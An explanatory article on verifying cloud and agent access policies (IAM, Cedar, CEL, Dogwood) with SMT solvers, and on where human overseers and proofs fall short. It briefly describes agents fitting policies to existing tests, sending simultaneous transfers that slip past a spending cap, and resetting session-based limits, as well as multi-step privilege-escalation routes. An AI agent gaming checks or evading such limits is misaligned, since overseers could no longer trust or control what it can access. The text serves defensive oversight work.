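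People can misread even a single operator when it looks like an ordinary word. In this logic, "red until green" guarantees that the green light will eventually come on. Students misread it in two ways, both natural in English. About half of the 57 students missed the guarantee at least once and thought the red light could stay on forever. Others thought the red light had to go off when the green light came on, which the formula does not require.

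### Can auditors read Cedar?

Cedar uses ordinary words too, and its developers consider this an advantage. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* presents a rule about discounts and asserts that auditors without a technical background can understand it. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ApplyBulkDiscount", resource)
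when { principal.tier == "Platinum" && context.quantity >= 50 }
unless { context.productTypes.containsAny(
           ["limited_edition", "seasonal_specials"]) };
```

Most auditors could probably explain that platinum customers get a discount when they order at least 50 items, with an exception for limited editions and seasonal specials. AWS's own paraphrase is much the same. But if a platinum customer orders 60 ordinary items and one limited edition, the paraphrase could mean that the discount still applies to the 60 ordinary items. The rule does not allow a discount on any part of that order, because `containsAny` is true if the order includes even one listed type.

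The word `unless` is a more serious problem. If a sign reads "Visitors may enter unless they are under 18," a 17-year-old may not enter. In a Cedar `permit`, the `unless` clause only limits what that one rule allows. Another `permit` could give a discount on every order above 500 items, including limited editions, despite the exception in the first rule. According to a comment above AWS's rule, only premium customers get bulk discounts. That is true if no other rule gives them to other customers, but an auditor can't tell that from this rule alone. To guarantee the exception regardless of other rules, the author would have to write a `forbid`.

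Two rules in the same article show the difficulty. One permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and the other forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each is about as readable as the discount rule, but together they leave gold customers with no refunds, because the `forbid` cancels everything the `permit` allows. AWS says that finding logical errors in policies "isn't easy for humans", and gives this as a reason for using automated analysis.

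The article cites no experiment with auditors. The claim is plausible if it means that a non-technical reader can get the gist of one well-written rule, and Cedar is certainly easier to read than temporal logic. But an auditor has to establish what a whole policy set permits, and understanding one rule does not show that a reader can do that.

### Where readers go wrong

The experiments are better evidence that people misread rules than of why they do, and Hurley and colleagues state that their data cannot settle the causes. But the logic of access policies is easy to misread in several ways, and participants' errors and complaints fit some of them. The examples below use a simplified notation, except for one in Cedar.

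The effect of a rule may depend on another rule, possibly in a different file:

```
Allow  Ana          delete  invoices
Deny   contractors  delete  invoices
```

Whether Ana can delete invoices depends on whether she is a contractor, and neither line contains that information. A reader looking for Ana's permissions finds a direct answer in the first line and may stop there. Jana's task had the same structure. Windows displayed the rules for each user or group separately, so the student had to know that Jana belonged to the second group to see that its denial applied to her.

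Double negatives are harder to read because the word at the start of the line suggests the wrong direction:

```
Allow  every action              reports/*
Deny   every action except read  reports/*
```

Together these lines allow only reading. If an agent changes "except read" to "except read and delete", the line that begins with Deny gets longer, but everyone can now delete the reports. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, the question that people most often got wrong contained a negation, and 32% of the answers to it were correct. Other questions with negations had ordinary scores, however, so negation alone doesn't make a rule hard.

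With wildcards, readers tend to think about what a name means, while the engine compares characters:

```
Allow  read  team/*
Deny   read  team/private/*
```

Anyone can read `team/archive/private/pay.csv` because the denial covers only names that begin with `team/private/`, but a reader may think it protects every folder called "private". According to Siu and colleagues, earlier experiments by Vinter found a similar habit among computer scientists trained in Z, another formal notation. When a specification referred to real-world things, they reasoned informally from what they knew about those things instead of from the logic.

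An exception can also have an exception of its own, as in this Cedar rule:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"view", resource)
unless { resource.private && !(principal in Group::"auditors") };
```

The rule lets anyone view anything, except that only auditors may view private records. To work this out, the reader has to work through two negations, `unless` and the exclamation mark, which means "not". Any further condition inside the `unless` clause makes the exception rarer, so the rule allows more. AWS gives an example in which an added condition looks stricter but loosens the rule. Four of Hurley and colleagues' participants complained about nested operators, but deeper nesting did not significantly reduce accuracy in either robot experiment, perhaps because even the simpler rules were difficult.

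Finally, several careful-looking rules can distract from one that makes them irrelevant:

```
Allow  read  reports/2026/summary.pdf
Allow  read  *
```

A wildcard is easy to notice in a two-line policy, but when Vatsa and colleagues placed one broad wildcard among several restrictive statements, 16 of 41 people failed to list everything the policy allowed. Vinter's experiments suggest one explanation. Readers treated a case as relevant when its words matched a rule's, even if the rule did not apply. Someone checking who can read the salary file may likewise look for lines containing the word "salary" and overlook a `*` that covers the file.

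These causes can also combine, as they do in the musician's policy.

### From files and robots to agent-written policies

The 45% from the first robot experiment is not an estimate of how often an overseer will judge a cloud policy correctly. Temporal logic describes how events unfold over time, which IAM and Cedar rules mostly do not. All the participants were new to the task, and nearly four-fifths were unfamiliar with formal methods. An overseer can also ask colleagues what a rule is for, or look up which permissions a program has used.

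Other differences suggest that access policies are harder to judge than the robot rules. The robot rules contained only 17 to 49 symbols, and participants had everything they needed in front of them. The policy for a working application can easily be longer, and its effect may depend on group memberships and on policies stored elsewhere. Participants also knew that failure meant losing the game, whereas an overseer often has to work out, while reading, what the owner would object to.

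Judging everything that a set of rules allows should be hard in any notation, because the difficulty does not come from the notation. The most direct support comes from the study by Vatsa and colleagues, in which more than half of the participants, reading raw JSON, thought access had changed between two versions of a policy that allowed exactly the same requests. The participants were graduate students and software engineers with moderate experience of IAM. The study tested only two situations, both designed to be tricky, so it shows that such readers can misread a policy but not how often they misread everyday ones.

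None of these experiments asked people to review a policy that an agent had written. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) comes closest. Its 14 participants described who should be able to use smart devices in familiar places, such as homes, offices and laboratories, and a system turned their preferences into policies. They then rated how well each final policy matched their intent. They were judging the policies against their own preferences, an advantage many overseers lack. But the ratings measure how well a policy seemed to fit, and that impression may be unreliable, since the experts in Siu and colleagues' experiment felt equally sure of their right and wrong answers.

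## What can an SMT-based analyzer prove about a policy?

People find it hardest to rule out every bad request, and an SMT-based policy analyzer can do that part of the work for them. The analyzer translates a policy into a logical formula about requests. A solver then either finds a request that makes the formula true or proves that no such request exists. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. A formula is satisfiable if something makes it true, and the theories are the solver's built-in rules for strings, numbers and other data.)

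*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al., 2018) describes Zelkova, the analyzer that AWS runs on IAM policies. Zelkova translates each policy into an SMT formula, and the translation is simple enough to follow by hand.

### From rules to a formula

The formula has a variable for each part of a request: *p* for the principal, *a* for the action, *r* for the resource, and one for each circumstance that the policy mentions. Each statement *S* becomes four requirements joined by "and":

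⟦S⟧ = (*p* is a listed principal) and (*a* is a listed action) and (*r* is a listed resource) and (every condition holds)

If a statement lists three actions, the second bracket becomes "*a* is the first, or the second, or the third". The analyzer then joins the allowing statements A₁, A₂, … with "or", does the same with the denying statements D₁, D₂, …, and excludes whatever the denials match:

⟦P⟧ = (⟦A₁⟧ or ⟦A₂⟧ or …) and not (⟦D₁⟧ or ⟦D₂⟧ or …)

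This is the difference *A* − *D* from the first section, written as logic. The formula ⟦P⟧ is true for exactly the requests in the permit set.

Different kinds of data need different translations. A simple wildcard pattern becomes a requirement that a name starts with, contains or ends with certain characters. A range of internet addresses such as 11.22.33.0/24 becomes a requirement that the first 24 of the address's 32 bits match those of 11.22.33.0. The solver can then prove, for example, that this range lies inside 11.22.0.0/16, which fixes only the first 16 bits.

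Conditions need particular care, because a request may lack the property that a condition refers to. Backes and colleagues give two nearly identical policies for a message queue. Both appear to accept messages only from a source called `mytopic`. The formula for the first policy requires the request to have a source and the source to be `mytopic`. The second policy adds the prefix `ForAllValues` to the condition, which changes the formula to "if the request has a source, it is `mytopic`". A request with no source satisfies this formula, so anyone can send messages to the queue.

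### The musician's bucket as a formula

The musician's policy allows anyone to read any object, and then denies reading everything except two patterns. In the formula, these statements become:

```
allow:  a = "s3:GetObject"
deny:   a = "s3:GetObject" and not (song or lyric)

song:   r starts with "mp3s/A1/"   and ends with ".mp3"
lyric:  r starts with "lyrics/A1/" and ends with ".txt"
```

Neither statement restricts *p*, because both apply to everyone. "Allow and not deny" simplifies to

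*a* = "s3:GetObject" and (song or lyric),

which is the permit set worked out earlier. If the analyzer asks whether any request satisfies this, the solver might return a request for `mp3s/A1/.mp3`. That is an odd name for a song, but an asterisk can stand for no characters at all.

For the policy that the musician started from, "allow and not deny" contradicts itself, and the solver reports that it is unsatisfiable.

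### Comparing a policy with what its owner wants

To compare a policy P with another policy Q, the analyzer asks whether any request satisfies

⟦P⟧ and not ⟦Q⟧,

that is, whether any request is allowed by P and not by Q.

| Solver's answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Satisfiable, with an example | P allows at least one request that Q refuses, such as the example |
| Unsatisfiable | Q allows every request that P allows |
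| Unknown | Neither of these has been established |

Swapping P and Q gives a second query, and the two results together determine which of the four relations from the first section holds. If both queries are unsatisfiable, the policies are equivalent, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains for Cedar.

Zelkova returns "unknown" when the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something the tool cannot translate. An overseer should not treat "unknown" as a pass, because a release process that stops only when the solver finds a bad request would let these policies through unchecked.

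Suppose the musician wants strangers to read only files that are directly in the two A1 folders. IAM has no wildcard that stops at a slash, but a reference policy can express the same thing with a denial. In simplified notation:

```
Allow  read  mp3s/A1/*.mp3   lyrics/A1/*.txt
Deny   read  mp3s/A1/*/*     lyrics/A1/*/*
```

The denied patterns match names that have another slash somewhere after `A1/`. The query "allowed by the musician's policy and not by the reference policy" is therefore satisfiable, and the solver could return this counterexample:

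```
principal:  stranger
action:     s3:GetObject
resource:   mp3s/A1/x/y.mp3
```

The solver has no list of the files in the bucket, so it generates a name. The musician has to recognize that a file in folder `x` stands for any file in any subfolder, including `unreleased/demo.mp3`. Someone who looked for `x/y.mp3`, found no such file and dismissed the result would miss the problem.

If the musician adds the reference policy's denial to the original policy and repeats the query, the query becomes unsatisfiable. The proof covers every possible name, so it also applies to anything the musician uploads later.

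A careless translation of the patterns would make the solver raise false alarms in this comparison. The pattern `mp3s/A1/*/*` matches names that have another slash after `mp3s/A1/`. If it were translated as "starts with `mp3s/A1/` and contains a slash", it would match every name with that prefix, because the prefix itself contains a slash. The reference policy would then refuse even `mp3s/A1/song.mp3`. Zelkova's developers had to exclude overlaps of this kind. In their example, `ab*bc` does not match `abc`, although `abc` starts with `ab` and ends with `bc`.

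A reference policy need not describe everything the owner wants. In an example from Backes and colleagues, a university wants people to fetch files from its computer science department's buckets only through the university's network. One statement in its reference policy allows fetching files through that network, and another allows every other action from anywhere. A policy then fails the comparison only if it lets someone fetch a file from outside the network. Without the second statement, a policy that allowed ordinary uploads would also fail.

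### Testing a handful of requests

The musician could instead test the original policy with a few requests. A stranger should be able to fetch `mp3s/A1/song.mp3`, but not the cover image or a song from A2, and should not be able to delete anything. Both the original policy and the reference policy pass all four tests. Only a test with a subfolder distinguishes them, and a musician who had thought of subfolders would probably have written a different policy.

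Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) adds a concern about agents: an agent may fit its policy too closely to the existing tests, so that the policy passes them and fails in production. The article announces a verifier for policies in Google's Common Expression Language (CEL), which uses a solver called Z3. In one example, a rule allows network ports 80 and 443 on production systems, and an agent rewrites it like this:

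```
before:  (is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
after:   is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

In CEL, "and" (`&&`) binds more tightly than "or" (`||`), so the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. Each of the 65,536 port numbers can occur inside or outside production, which makes 131,072 combinations. The two rules disagree on exactly one of them, port 443 outside production. The solver finds this difference even if no one thinks to test for it, though a good tester might well do so.

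### Zelkova in use

Backes and colleagues measured Zelkova on one million randomly chosen questions. It answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read and translate the policies. In 2018, AWS's services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives the current figure as a billion.

Programs submit many of these questions automatically. AWS Config, a service that monitors customers' settings, runs a check whenever a policy changes. The S3 management page labels each bucket "Public" or "Not public" based on Zelkova's result, and S3's Block Public Access setting can reject a new bucket policy that would make the bucket public. IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service that also uses Zelkova, looks for resources that outsiders can reach. It also lets developers check a policy before they use it, and in July 2024 AWS added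 a check for public access.

These checks suit an owner who wants nothing to be public. They would not help the musician, because the bucket is correctly labeled "Public" both before and after the correction that protects the demo.

The 2018 version of Zelkova could report that one policy was broader than another, but it did not give the user an example of a request that only the broader policy allowed. Backes and colleagues listed providing such examples as future work. Without an example, an overseer knows that something is wrong but still has to read the policy to find it.

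### Why wildcards are hard

According to Backes and colleagues, IAM's wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and every known method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case.

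The difficulty is that a single name may have to match several patterns and avoid several others. To check a name against one pattern, a program reads the name character by character and tracks its position in the pattern. With ten patterns of 20 characters each, it has to track ten positions at once, which can form about 20¹⁰, or ten trillion, combinations. Storing the current combination takes little memory, but a search for a suitable name may have to go through a great many of them.

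General-purpose solvers can fail on questions that look easy. Backes and colleagues asked Z3 and another solver, CVC4, whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, and neither could answer. No such string exists, because the first asterisk in the second pattern can stand for the extra `b` and whatever follows it.

AWS therefore built an extension of Z3 that handles patterns by a slower but more dependable method. Zelkova runs it alongside the two standard solvers and uses whichever answer comes first. In a sample of two million checks, the extension was fastest in only 525, but the other solvers would often never have finished those. At ten million checks a day, the same rate would give more than 2,600 such cases.

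Huawei's cloud business has a similar analyzer and reports more trouble with speed. In *RELIA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that Z3 alone failed to finish within three seconds for 26% of real policies. This does not contradict AWS's figure, since Zelkova runs several solvers at once and the two companies measured different policies and questions. But it suggests that an organisation connecting a standard solver to its own policy language should not expect AWS's speed.

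RELIA, the researchers' remedy, sorts strings into classes before the solver starts. The musician's policy distinguishes only three kinds of object name: those that match the song pattern, those that match the lyrics pattern, and all others. RELIA would number them 1, 2 and 3, and replace the requirements on characters with "*r* is 1 or 2". The solver then works with small integers instead of an infinite set of strings. Each of 506 real policies from Huawei had fewer than 12 classes. The method sped up nearly 95% of the analyses of real policies, by a factor of about eight on average, even when Huawei was already running three solvers together.

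### What Cedar leaves out

AWS had to fit Zelkova to an existing policy language, but it designed Cedar with analysis in mind. Cedar has no general loops. Its rules can match text only against simple patterns with asterisks as wildcards, and can multiply a number only by a constant. A rule can check whether a set contains certain items, but cannot apply an arbitrary test to each item.

Policy authors give up some flexibility for this. Rego, a popular language for the same purpose, has recursive rules and more powerful text matching. However, it derives from Datalog, and Cutler and colleagues point out that no procedure can decide in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. CEL rules can apply a test to each item in a list and call functions that developers define. If a possible violation depends on such a function and Google's verifier has no translation for it, the verifier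 reports "Inconclusive".

Cedar's restrictions allow its symbolic compiler, the program that translates policies for the solver, to produce formulas with three useful properties:

- They are decidable, so some procedure can always settle them.
- The translation is sound, so if the analysis proves that a policy has a property, the policy has it for every request.
- It is also complete, so if the analysis reports a violation, a real request causes it.

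According to Torlak, Zelkova is sound but not complete. A decidable question can still take a long time to answer, and because Cedar also has an asterisk wildcard, a solver could time out on a difficult policy.

Completeness takes extra work when policies use groups. Cedar lets teams belong to other teams, but never in a circle. A solver that lacks this rule may produce an impossible counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Cedar's compiler prevents this by adding formulas that forbid circles among only the teams and other items that the policy can look up, which form a finite list. A formula that forbade circles among all possible teams would cover an infinite collection and make the problem undecidable again.

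The solver's answer may still contain a circle outside that list. In Torlak's example, a learning platform lets anyone take introductory computer science courses, and the analyzer checks whether the platform's policy denies everything. The solver's answer has Alice taking a course called "Lean 101", but it also contains a category named "All" that belongs to itself. A separate program, the counterexample extractor, repairs this and cuts the answer down to a small, consistent example. The overseer gets a request and the data that make the policy allow it, which in this case are that the course has level 100 and belongs to the category "CS". The data matter because Cedar might refuse the same request if the course were in a different category.

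Torlak used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the compiler and the extractor correct, assuming the solver works correctly. Writing formal models of the tools took 158 hours, and proving them correct took 505. The proofs uncovered subtle bugs in the translation, which is a good reason to be cautious about analyzers that have been tested but not proved correct.

In tests by Cutler and colleagues, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Torlak's demonstration tool sent a solver 448 questions about a sample application with 15 policies and finished in seven seconds. The analysis is therefore fast enough to run on every change an agent proposes, at least for policy sets of that size.

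### Checks that need no specification

An analyzer can find some mistakes from the formula alone, without knowing what the owner wants. Cedar Analysis, a set of open-source tools that AWS released in 2025, checks for several of them. AWS's AgentCore service uses the same technology on policies that control agents' tools.

| Finding | What the solver proves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grants nothing | No request satisfies the policy | The musician's first policy |
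| Grants everything | No request for a given action fails to satisfy it | A discount on orders of "100 or more, or fewer than 100" items |
| Contradictory conditions | No request satisfies one particular rule | Refunds for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum |
| One rule cancels another | No request satisfies a `permit` without also satisfying a `forbid` | A `permit` for refunds under $100, with a `forbid` on all refunds under $500 |
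| Redundant rule | No request satisfies one `permit` without also satisfying another | "Owners may view photos" beside "anyone may view photos" |

Cedar's command-line tool can also verify that a policy never produces an error while it runs. This is especially valuable for `forbid` rules, because a `forbid` rule that produces an error blocks nothing.

When AgentCore converts a customer's English into Cedar, the analyzer checks the resulting rules, and the language model that wrote them uses any errors to correct its draft. AWS says this makes the policies significantly more accurate, but gives no figures. When a customer attaches a policy to a gateway, the service checks how all the rules work together. If it finds a logical error, it rejects the change and describes the problem.

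These findings are warnings, and some may be harmless. For example, the musician's first policy grants nothing, which is a sensible place to start. Torlak ran similar checks on eight sample applications that Cedar's developers had published, and found redundant or overlapping rules in three. A redundant rule does not change what a policy permits today, but it can mislead a later reader, who might delete one of two overlapping permissions and believe they had removed the access.

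A policy can also pass all of these checks and still be wrong. The payment policy from the second section, for example, has one rule for approved invoices during business hours and another for the company's network. The policy grants something, since managers can pay invoices, but not everything, since nobody else can. Neither rule contradicts itself, and there is no `forbid` to cancel them. Neither is redundant, because only the first covers an approved invoice paid from home at noon, and only the second covers an unapproved one paid at the office. So the analyzer reports nothing, even though managers can pay unapproved invoices at midnight from the company's network.

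### Checks that need a specification

To catch the midnight payments, someone has to tell the analyzer that they are forbidden. In Cedar, as in IAM, a reference policy can do this:

```
permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { context.officeHours };
```

The `permit` allows everything, so that the comparison ignores all other matters, and the `forbid` states the one requirement under review. The query "allowed by the payment policy and not by the reference policy" now has an answer:

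```
principal.manager      = true
context.officeNetwork  = true
context.officeHours    = false
resource.approved      = false
```

An overseer can see what is wrong here without understanding how the two payment rules interact. But the reference policy covers only business hours, so this comparison would not reveal whether the payment policy also let managers pay unapproved invoices from home during the day.

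CEL's verifier accepts requirements as assumptions and assertions. For example, a developer can assume that a request has no approval and does not come from an administrator, and assert that the policy refuses it. The verifier then searches for a request that fits the assumptions but that the policy allows.

The previous version of a policy can also serve as the reference, so nobody has to write a new one. In an example from AWS, a policy gives a discount on orders of 50 or more items unless they include a limited edition. An edit narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. Cedar Analysis reports that refunds are unaffected and that the discount rule has become more permissive. An order of 73 limited-edition items, for example, now gets the discount that the old policy refused. The analyzer cannot determine whether the shop wanted this change. The comparison also assumes that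 the old policy was sound, so if both versions mistakenly allow midnight payments, it will not reveal the mistake.

All these references set an upper bound on access, and a policy that refuses every request stays within any upper bound. An owner also needs a lower bound to make sure that people can still do their work. For the finance managers, this could be a policy that permits paying approved invoices during business hours. The analyzer then reverses the query and looks for a request that the lower bound allows but the policy under review does not. Amazon GuardDuty, a service that looks for signs of attack, uses Zelkova in a similar way to confirm that a new customer's policy includes the permissions the service needs. *AutoCedar* (2026) applies the idea to policies that language models write. Many of the requirements are expressed as Cedar policies, and a failed comparison returns a concrete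 request that the model's policy wrongly allows or refuses.

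## What can a correct proof leave out?

An analyzer's proof covers only the policies in its formula, as they stand when someone runs the check. A person or program's actual access may also depend on other policies, permissions they can change, and earlier events. A correct proof can therefore mislead an overseer about who can access what.

### Access that depends on several policies

Zelkova's formula describes one IAM policy, but AWS often checks several before allowing or denying a request. A bucket may have its own policy, and so may the role or user making the request. An organisation can also set limits for all its accounts, and a "permissions boundary" can cap what one role or user may do.

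*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why analyzing each policy separately and combining the answers fails. In its example, a role called Ace in account 111 asks to read a file in the bucket Photo, which belongs to account 222.

| Photo's policy | Ace's own policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Allows account 111 | None | Denied |
| None | Allows reading Photo | Denied |
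| Allows account 111 | Allows reading Photo | Allowed |

In the last row, the bucket's owner grants access to account 111 and lets the account's administrator decide who can use that access. The administrator picks Ace, but the bucket's policy doesn't name Ace. Its formula requires *p* = "111", and Ace's requests have *p* = "111/Ace". An analyzer that examined only this policy would correctly prove that the policy does not match Ace's request, even though Ace could read the photos.

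Requiring both policies to allow the request doesn't help, since the bucket's policy, taken alone, refuses Ace in the last row too. IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, the tool that Barnett and colleagues built at AWS, evaluates the bucket's policy twice, once for Ace and once for account 111. If no policy contains a matching denial, its formula for this example amounts to

allowed = (Ace's policy allows Ace) and (Photo's policy allows Ace or allows account 111).

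Checking only one policy can also produce a false alarm. A bucket's policy may allow a role access that the role's own policy explicitly denies, in which case the role has no access.

Amazon uses the tool to find everyone who can reach sensitive data such as payment and health records. Another internal team runs it before changing organisation-wide limits, to check that the change won't allow forbidden access or block access that applications need. The tool answered 99% of a million requests within 349 milliseconds, so speed is not much of an obstacle. In 2025 it was an internal service, and Barnett and colleagues described tools for customers as a next step. A customer who checks a single policy still has to find out which other policies apply.

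Cedar has less of this problem, because an analyzer can translate an application's whole policy set into one formula. But some access may not involve the policy set. AWS notes that the rules in AgentCore apply to tool traffic that goes through the gateway. If an agent also has a database password and a direct connection to the database, a proof about its tools does not cover what it can do there.

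### Access that takes several steps

A role may be unable to read a bucket but able to change the bucket's policy. A proof that the role cannot read the bucket then holds only until the role grants itself access. A role may also be able to take on a second role that already has access. To find these indirect routes to access, a tool has to model both whether the policies allow each action and what the action does to the policies.

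*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) finds such attacks with model checking, a method that explores the states a system can reach. Each state consists of the current policies and the identities an attacker controls. The user chooses a target, such as reading files in a certain bucket, and the tool uses a solver to check whether an attacker can reach it in one step. If not, the tool extends the solver's formula to two steps, then three, up to a chosen limit. When the solver finds a route, it returns the list of steps.

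The researchers assumed that an attacker who can rewrite a policy will make it as permissive as possible, so the solver does not have to consider every policy the attacker might write. They also replaced names with yes-or-no variables that record which patterns a name matches, much as RELIA sorts strings into classes. With this change, searches for routes of up to five steps took less than 40 seconds in accounts with 200 to 700 resources, while several searches without it timed out after 20 minutes.

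A security team at a large financial institution tried the tool on policies that were not yet in production, covering about 100 accounts. In 99 of the team's 141 searches, the tool found at least one route to the target. About 60% of the routes had only one step, and just two had five. A tool that combined the current policies correctly could have found the one-step routes, because they needed no chain.

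Some of the one-step routes belonged to users or programs that were supposed to have access. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of all the findings needed fixing. They count every route of two or more steps as a fault, which implies that only about one in six one-step routes was a mistake. The findings come from one institution, so the proportions could be quite different elsewhere.

One of the faults would have been easy to miss when reading the policy. Somebody had apparently copied the policy from another account, including a statement that denied certain actions to a role. The new account had a role with the same name, but the statement still contained the old account's number, so it blocked nothing in the new account.

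The 42 searches without a result stopped at ten steps. Shevrin and Margalit had left out the part of the algorithm that can prove that longer routes don't exist. They report that the targets were unreachable, but caution that "no results" is not a proof and that someone should examine such cases further. The model also covers only the methods of gaining access that its developers added, and security researchers keep finding new ones.

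Zelkova does not model these steps, and IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer checks policies only as it receives them. An overseer can partly address this with a reference policy that forbids an agent from changing any policy or taking on another role. An ordinary comparison of the two policies can then prove that the agent's policy does not allow those first steps, provided the reference policy lists every action that could start a chain.

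### What counts as "public"

Before an analyzer can prove that a bucket is not public, someone has to define "public" precisely. AWS wanted a definition that matches customers' intuitions and needs no information from them, so that they can turn on S3's Block Public Access with one click. Zelkova sets aside the parts of a policy that grant access only to trusted parties, such as a particular AWS account, and classifies the policy as public if the rest allows any access.

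D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain how internet addresses complicate this in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*. A company may own the block 19.0.0.0/8, which contains every address that begins with 19. If Zelkova counted each address separately, it would label a bucket public even if the bucket was open only to the company's own network. But if it treated every block of that size as trusted, a policy could list all 256 of them and admit the entire internet without being labeled public.

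After talking with customers, AWS set the limit at the size of one such block. A policy is public if it allows requests from more than 2²⁴ addresses, or 16,777,216. (This applies to the older and shorter type of internet address, IPv4.)

D'Antoni and colleagues work through a policy that contains these three statements, among others:

```
Allow  Bob       from 20.0.0.0/7
Allow  Alice     from 14.0.0.0/7
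Deny   everyone  from 14.0.0.0/8
```

Each allowed range contains 2²⁵ addresses. The denial removes half of Alice's range, so the policy admits requests from 2²⁵ + 2²⁴ addresses, about 50 million. This exceeds the limit of 2²⁴, so the policy is public. The names don't make these statements trusted, because AWS does not assign usernames. If the owner deletes Bob's statement, exactly 2²⁴ addresses remain, and the policy no longer counts as public because it doesn't exceed the limit.

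To count the addresses that a policy allows, Zelkova groups addresses that the policy treats alike. The solver tests one address from each group, and Zelkova adds up the sizes of the allowed groups. This took less than three seconds for 99.999% of 700,000 policies.

The threshold is sensible for a check that has no information about the customer. Still, a bucket labeled "Not public" may be open to one in every 256 IPv4 addresses, regardless of who owns them. If the company mistyped 19.0.0.0/8 as 18.0.0.0/8, the bucket would be open to someone else's network and the count would stay the same. An owner who knows the company's addresses can catch such errors by checking the bucket's policy against a reference policy that allows only those addresses.

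### Rules about earlier actions

Cedar evaluates each request without considering earlier ones. Suppose a policy lets an agent transfer up to $2,000 at a time, but the agent's owner wants to limit the total to $5,000. Three transfers of $2,000 would exceed that limit, even though the policy permits each one. A proof that the policy never allows a transfer above $2,000 would be correct, but it would not enforce the limit on the total.

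In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that adds rules about an agent's earlier actions. One example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits an agent to sell shares only if, within the past hour, someone approved a sale of the same number of shares in the same stock. Other rules can limit how often an agent uses a tool or keep a running total. AgentCore supports Dogwood, so it can already enforce some limits on sequences of actions that Cedar alone cannot express.

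These rules make a new kind of mistake possible. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) recounts an example from AWS in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers lets all three through, because the total is still zero when the requests arrive. Changing one word in the rule, from `response` to `request`, makes it add up requested transfers instead, so the engine refuses the third.

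A sample rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* seems to have the same weakness. To limit each approval to one transfer, the rule permits a transfer if no other transfer has completed since the last approval. Two transfers sent together would apparently both pass, since neither has completed when the engine checks the other. AWS advises developers to wait for one action's response before sending a request that depends on it. That works for a cooperative agent, but the rule should also stop an agent that sends both transfers at once.

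An analyzer that could search through sequences of requests would help here. But according to InfoQ, Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Someone who adds a spending cap to a Cedar policy to limit the agent can therefore no longer analyze the complete policy set.

Part of the analysis might be recoverable, because Dogwood turns each temporal condition into a field and fills it in from the agent's history before Cedar decides. An analyzer could in principle consider every value that field might have. It could then prove, for instance, that interns can never transfer money, whatever has happened before, but not that the total stays below $5,000.

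Dogwood's rules also cover less history in AgentCore than an overseer might assume, because they apply within a single session and can look back at most 24 hours. The calling program supplies the session's identifier, so it can reset a count by starting a new session. AWS warns that such limits are not a security control against a determined caller. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a bank that wants to limit each customer to ten transfers a day across all sessions. AgentCore cannot enforce that limit, however the bank words the rule.

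Other developers face the same choice between analysis and history. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in a restricted environment, is adopting Cedar partly because a solver can always settle comparisons between policies. Support for temporal policies is still planned as future work. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AWS has introduced Greenlight, which uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break a company's rules. Blocking a bad call can prevent harm, but it doesn't show an overseer in advance what a policy permits.

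### Permissions that run out

Adding an allowing rule never removes access in IAM or Cedar, but widening a permission can remove access when permissions are used up. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has two permissions, each allowing one deletion. The first covers file B and the second covers file A. A developer then widens the first to cover either file. For each deletion, the system searches the permissions in order and uses up the first one that fits. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B.

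| What the agent tries | Original permissions | After widening the first |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B, then A | Works | Works |
| Delete A, then B | Works | Fails at B |
| Delete A twice | Fails | Works |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission, and the remaining one does not cover B. The wider permission therefore blocks a legitimate task and allows A to be deleted a second time. Comparing single requests would miss both effects, because the agent could delete either file first before the change and still can after it.

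A better way of choosing permissions would not solve the problem in general. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent begins with A. The system has to use up one of them without knowing whether the agent will need B or C next, so either choice can be wrong.

Agenra, a policy language and enforcement system from two American universities, can check such changes in advance. It looks for a proof that whenever the old permissions could cover an action, the new ones can too, however many actions came before. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 test revisions, of which 21 kept every task working. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the other 30. Because the researchers wrote the revisions themselves, Agenra may be less accurate on changes that developers make. It also certified one real change, an increased usage limit in an open-source application.

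A certified change can still be unsafe. In another test, a policy lets an agent email a report once. Raising the limit to two keeps every existing task working but also permits a second email. An overseer therefore needs a separate check for forbidden actions. Agenra's proofs also assume that calls happen one at a time, so they would not cover the three simultaneous transfers.

### A proof about the wrong language

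Finally, an analyzer can model the policy language incorrectly. If its developers assumed that an asterisk in IAM does not match slashes, the analyzer would prove that strangers cannot read `mp3s/A1/unreleased/demo.mp3`. The proof would be valid under that assumption, but an asterisk in an S3 policy does match slashes.

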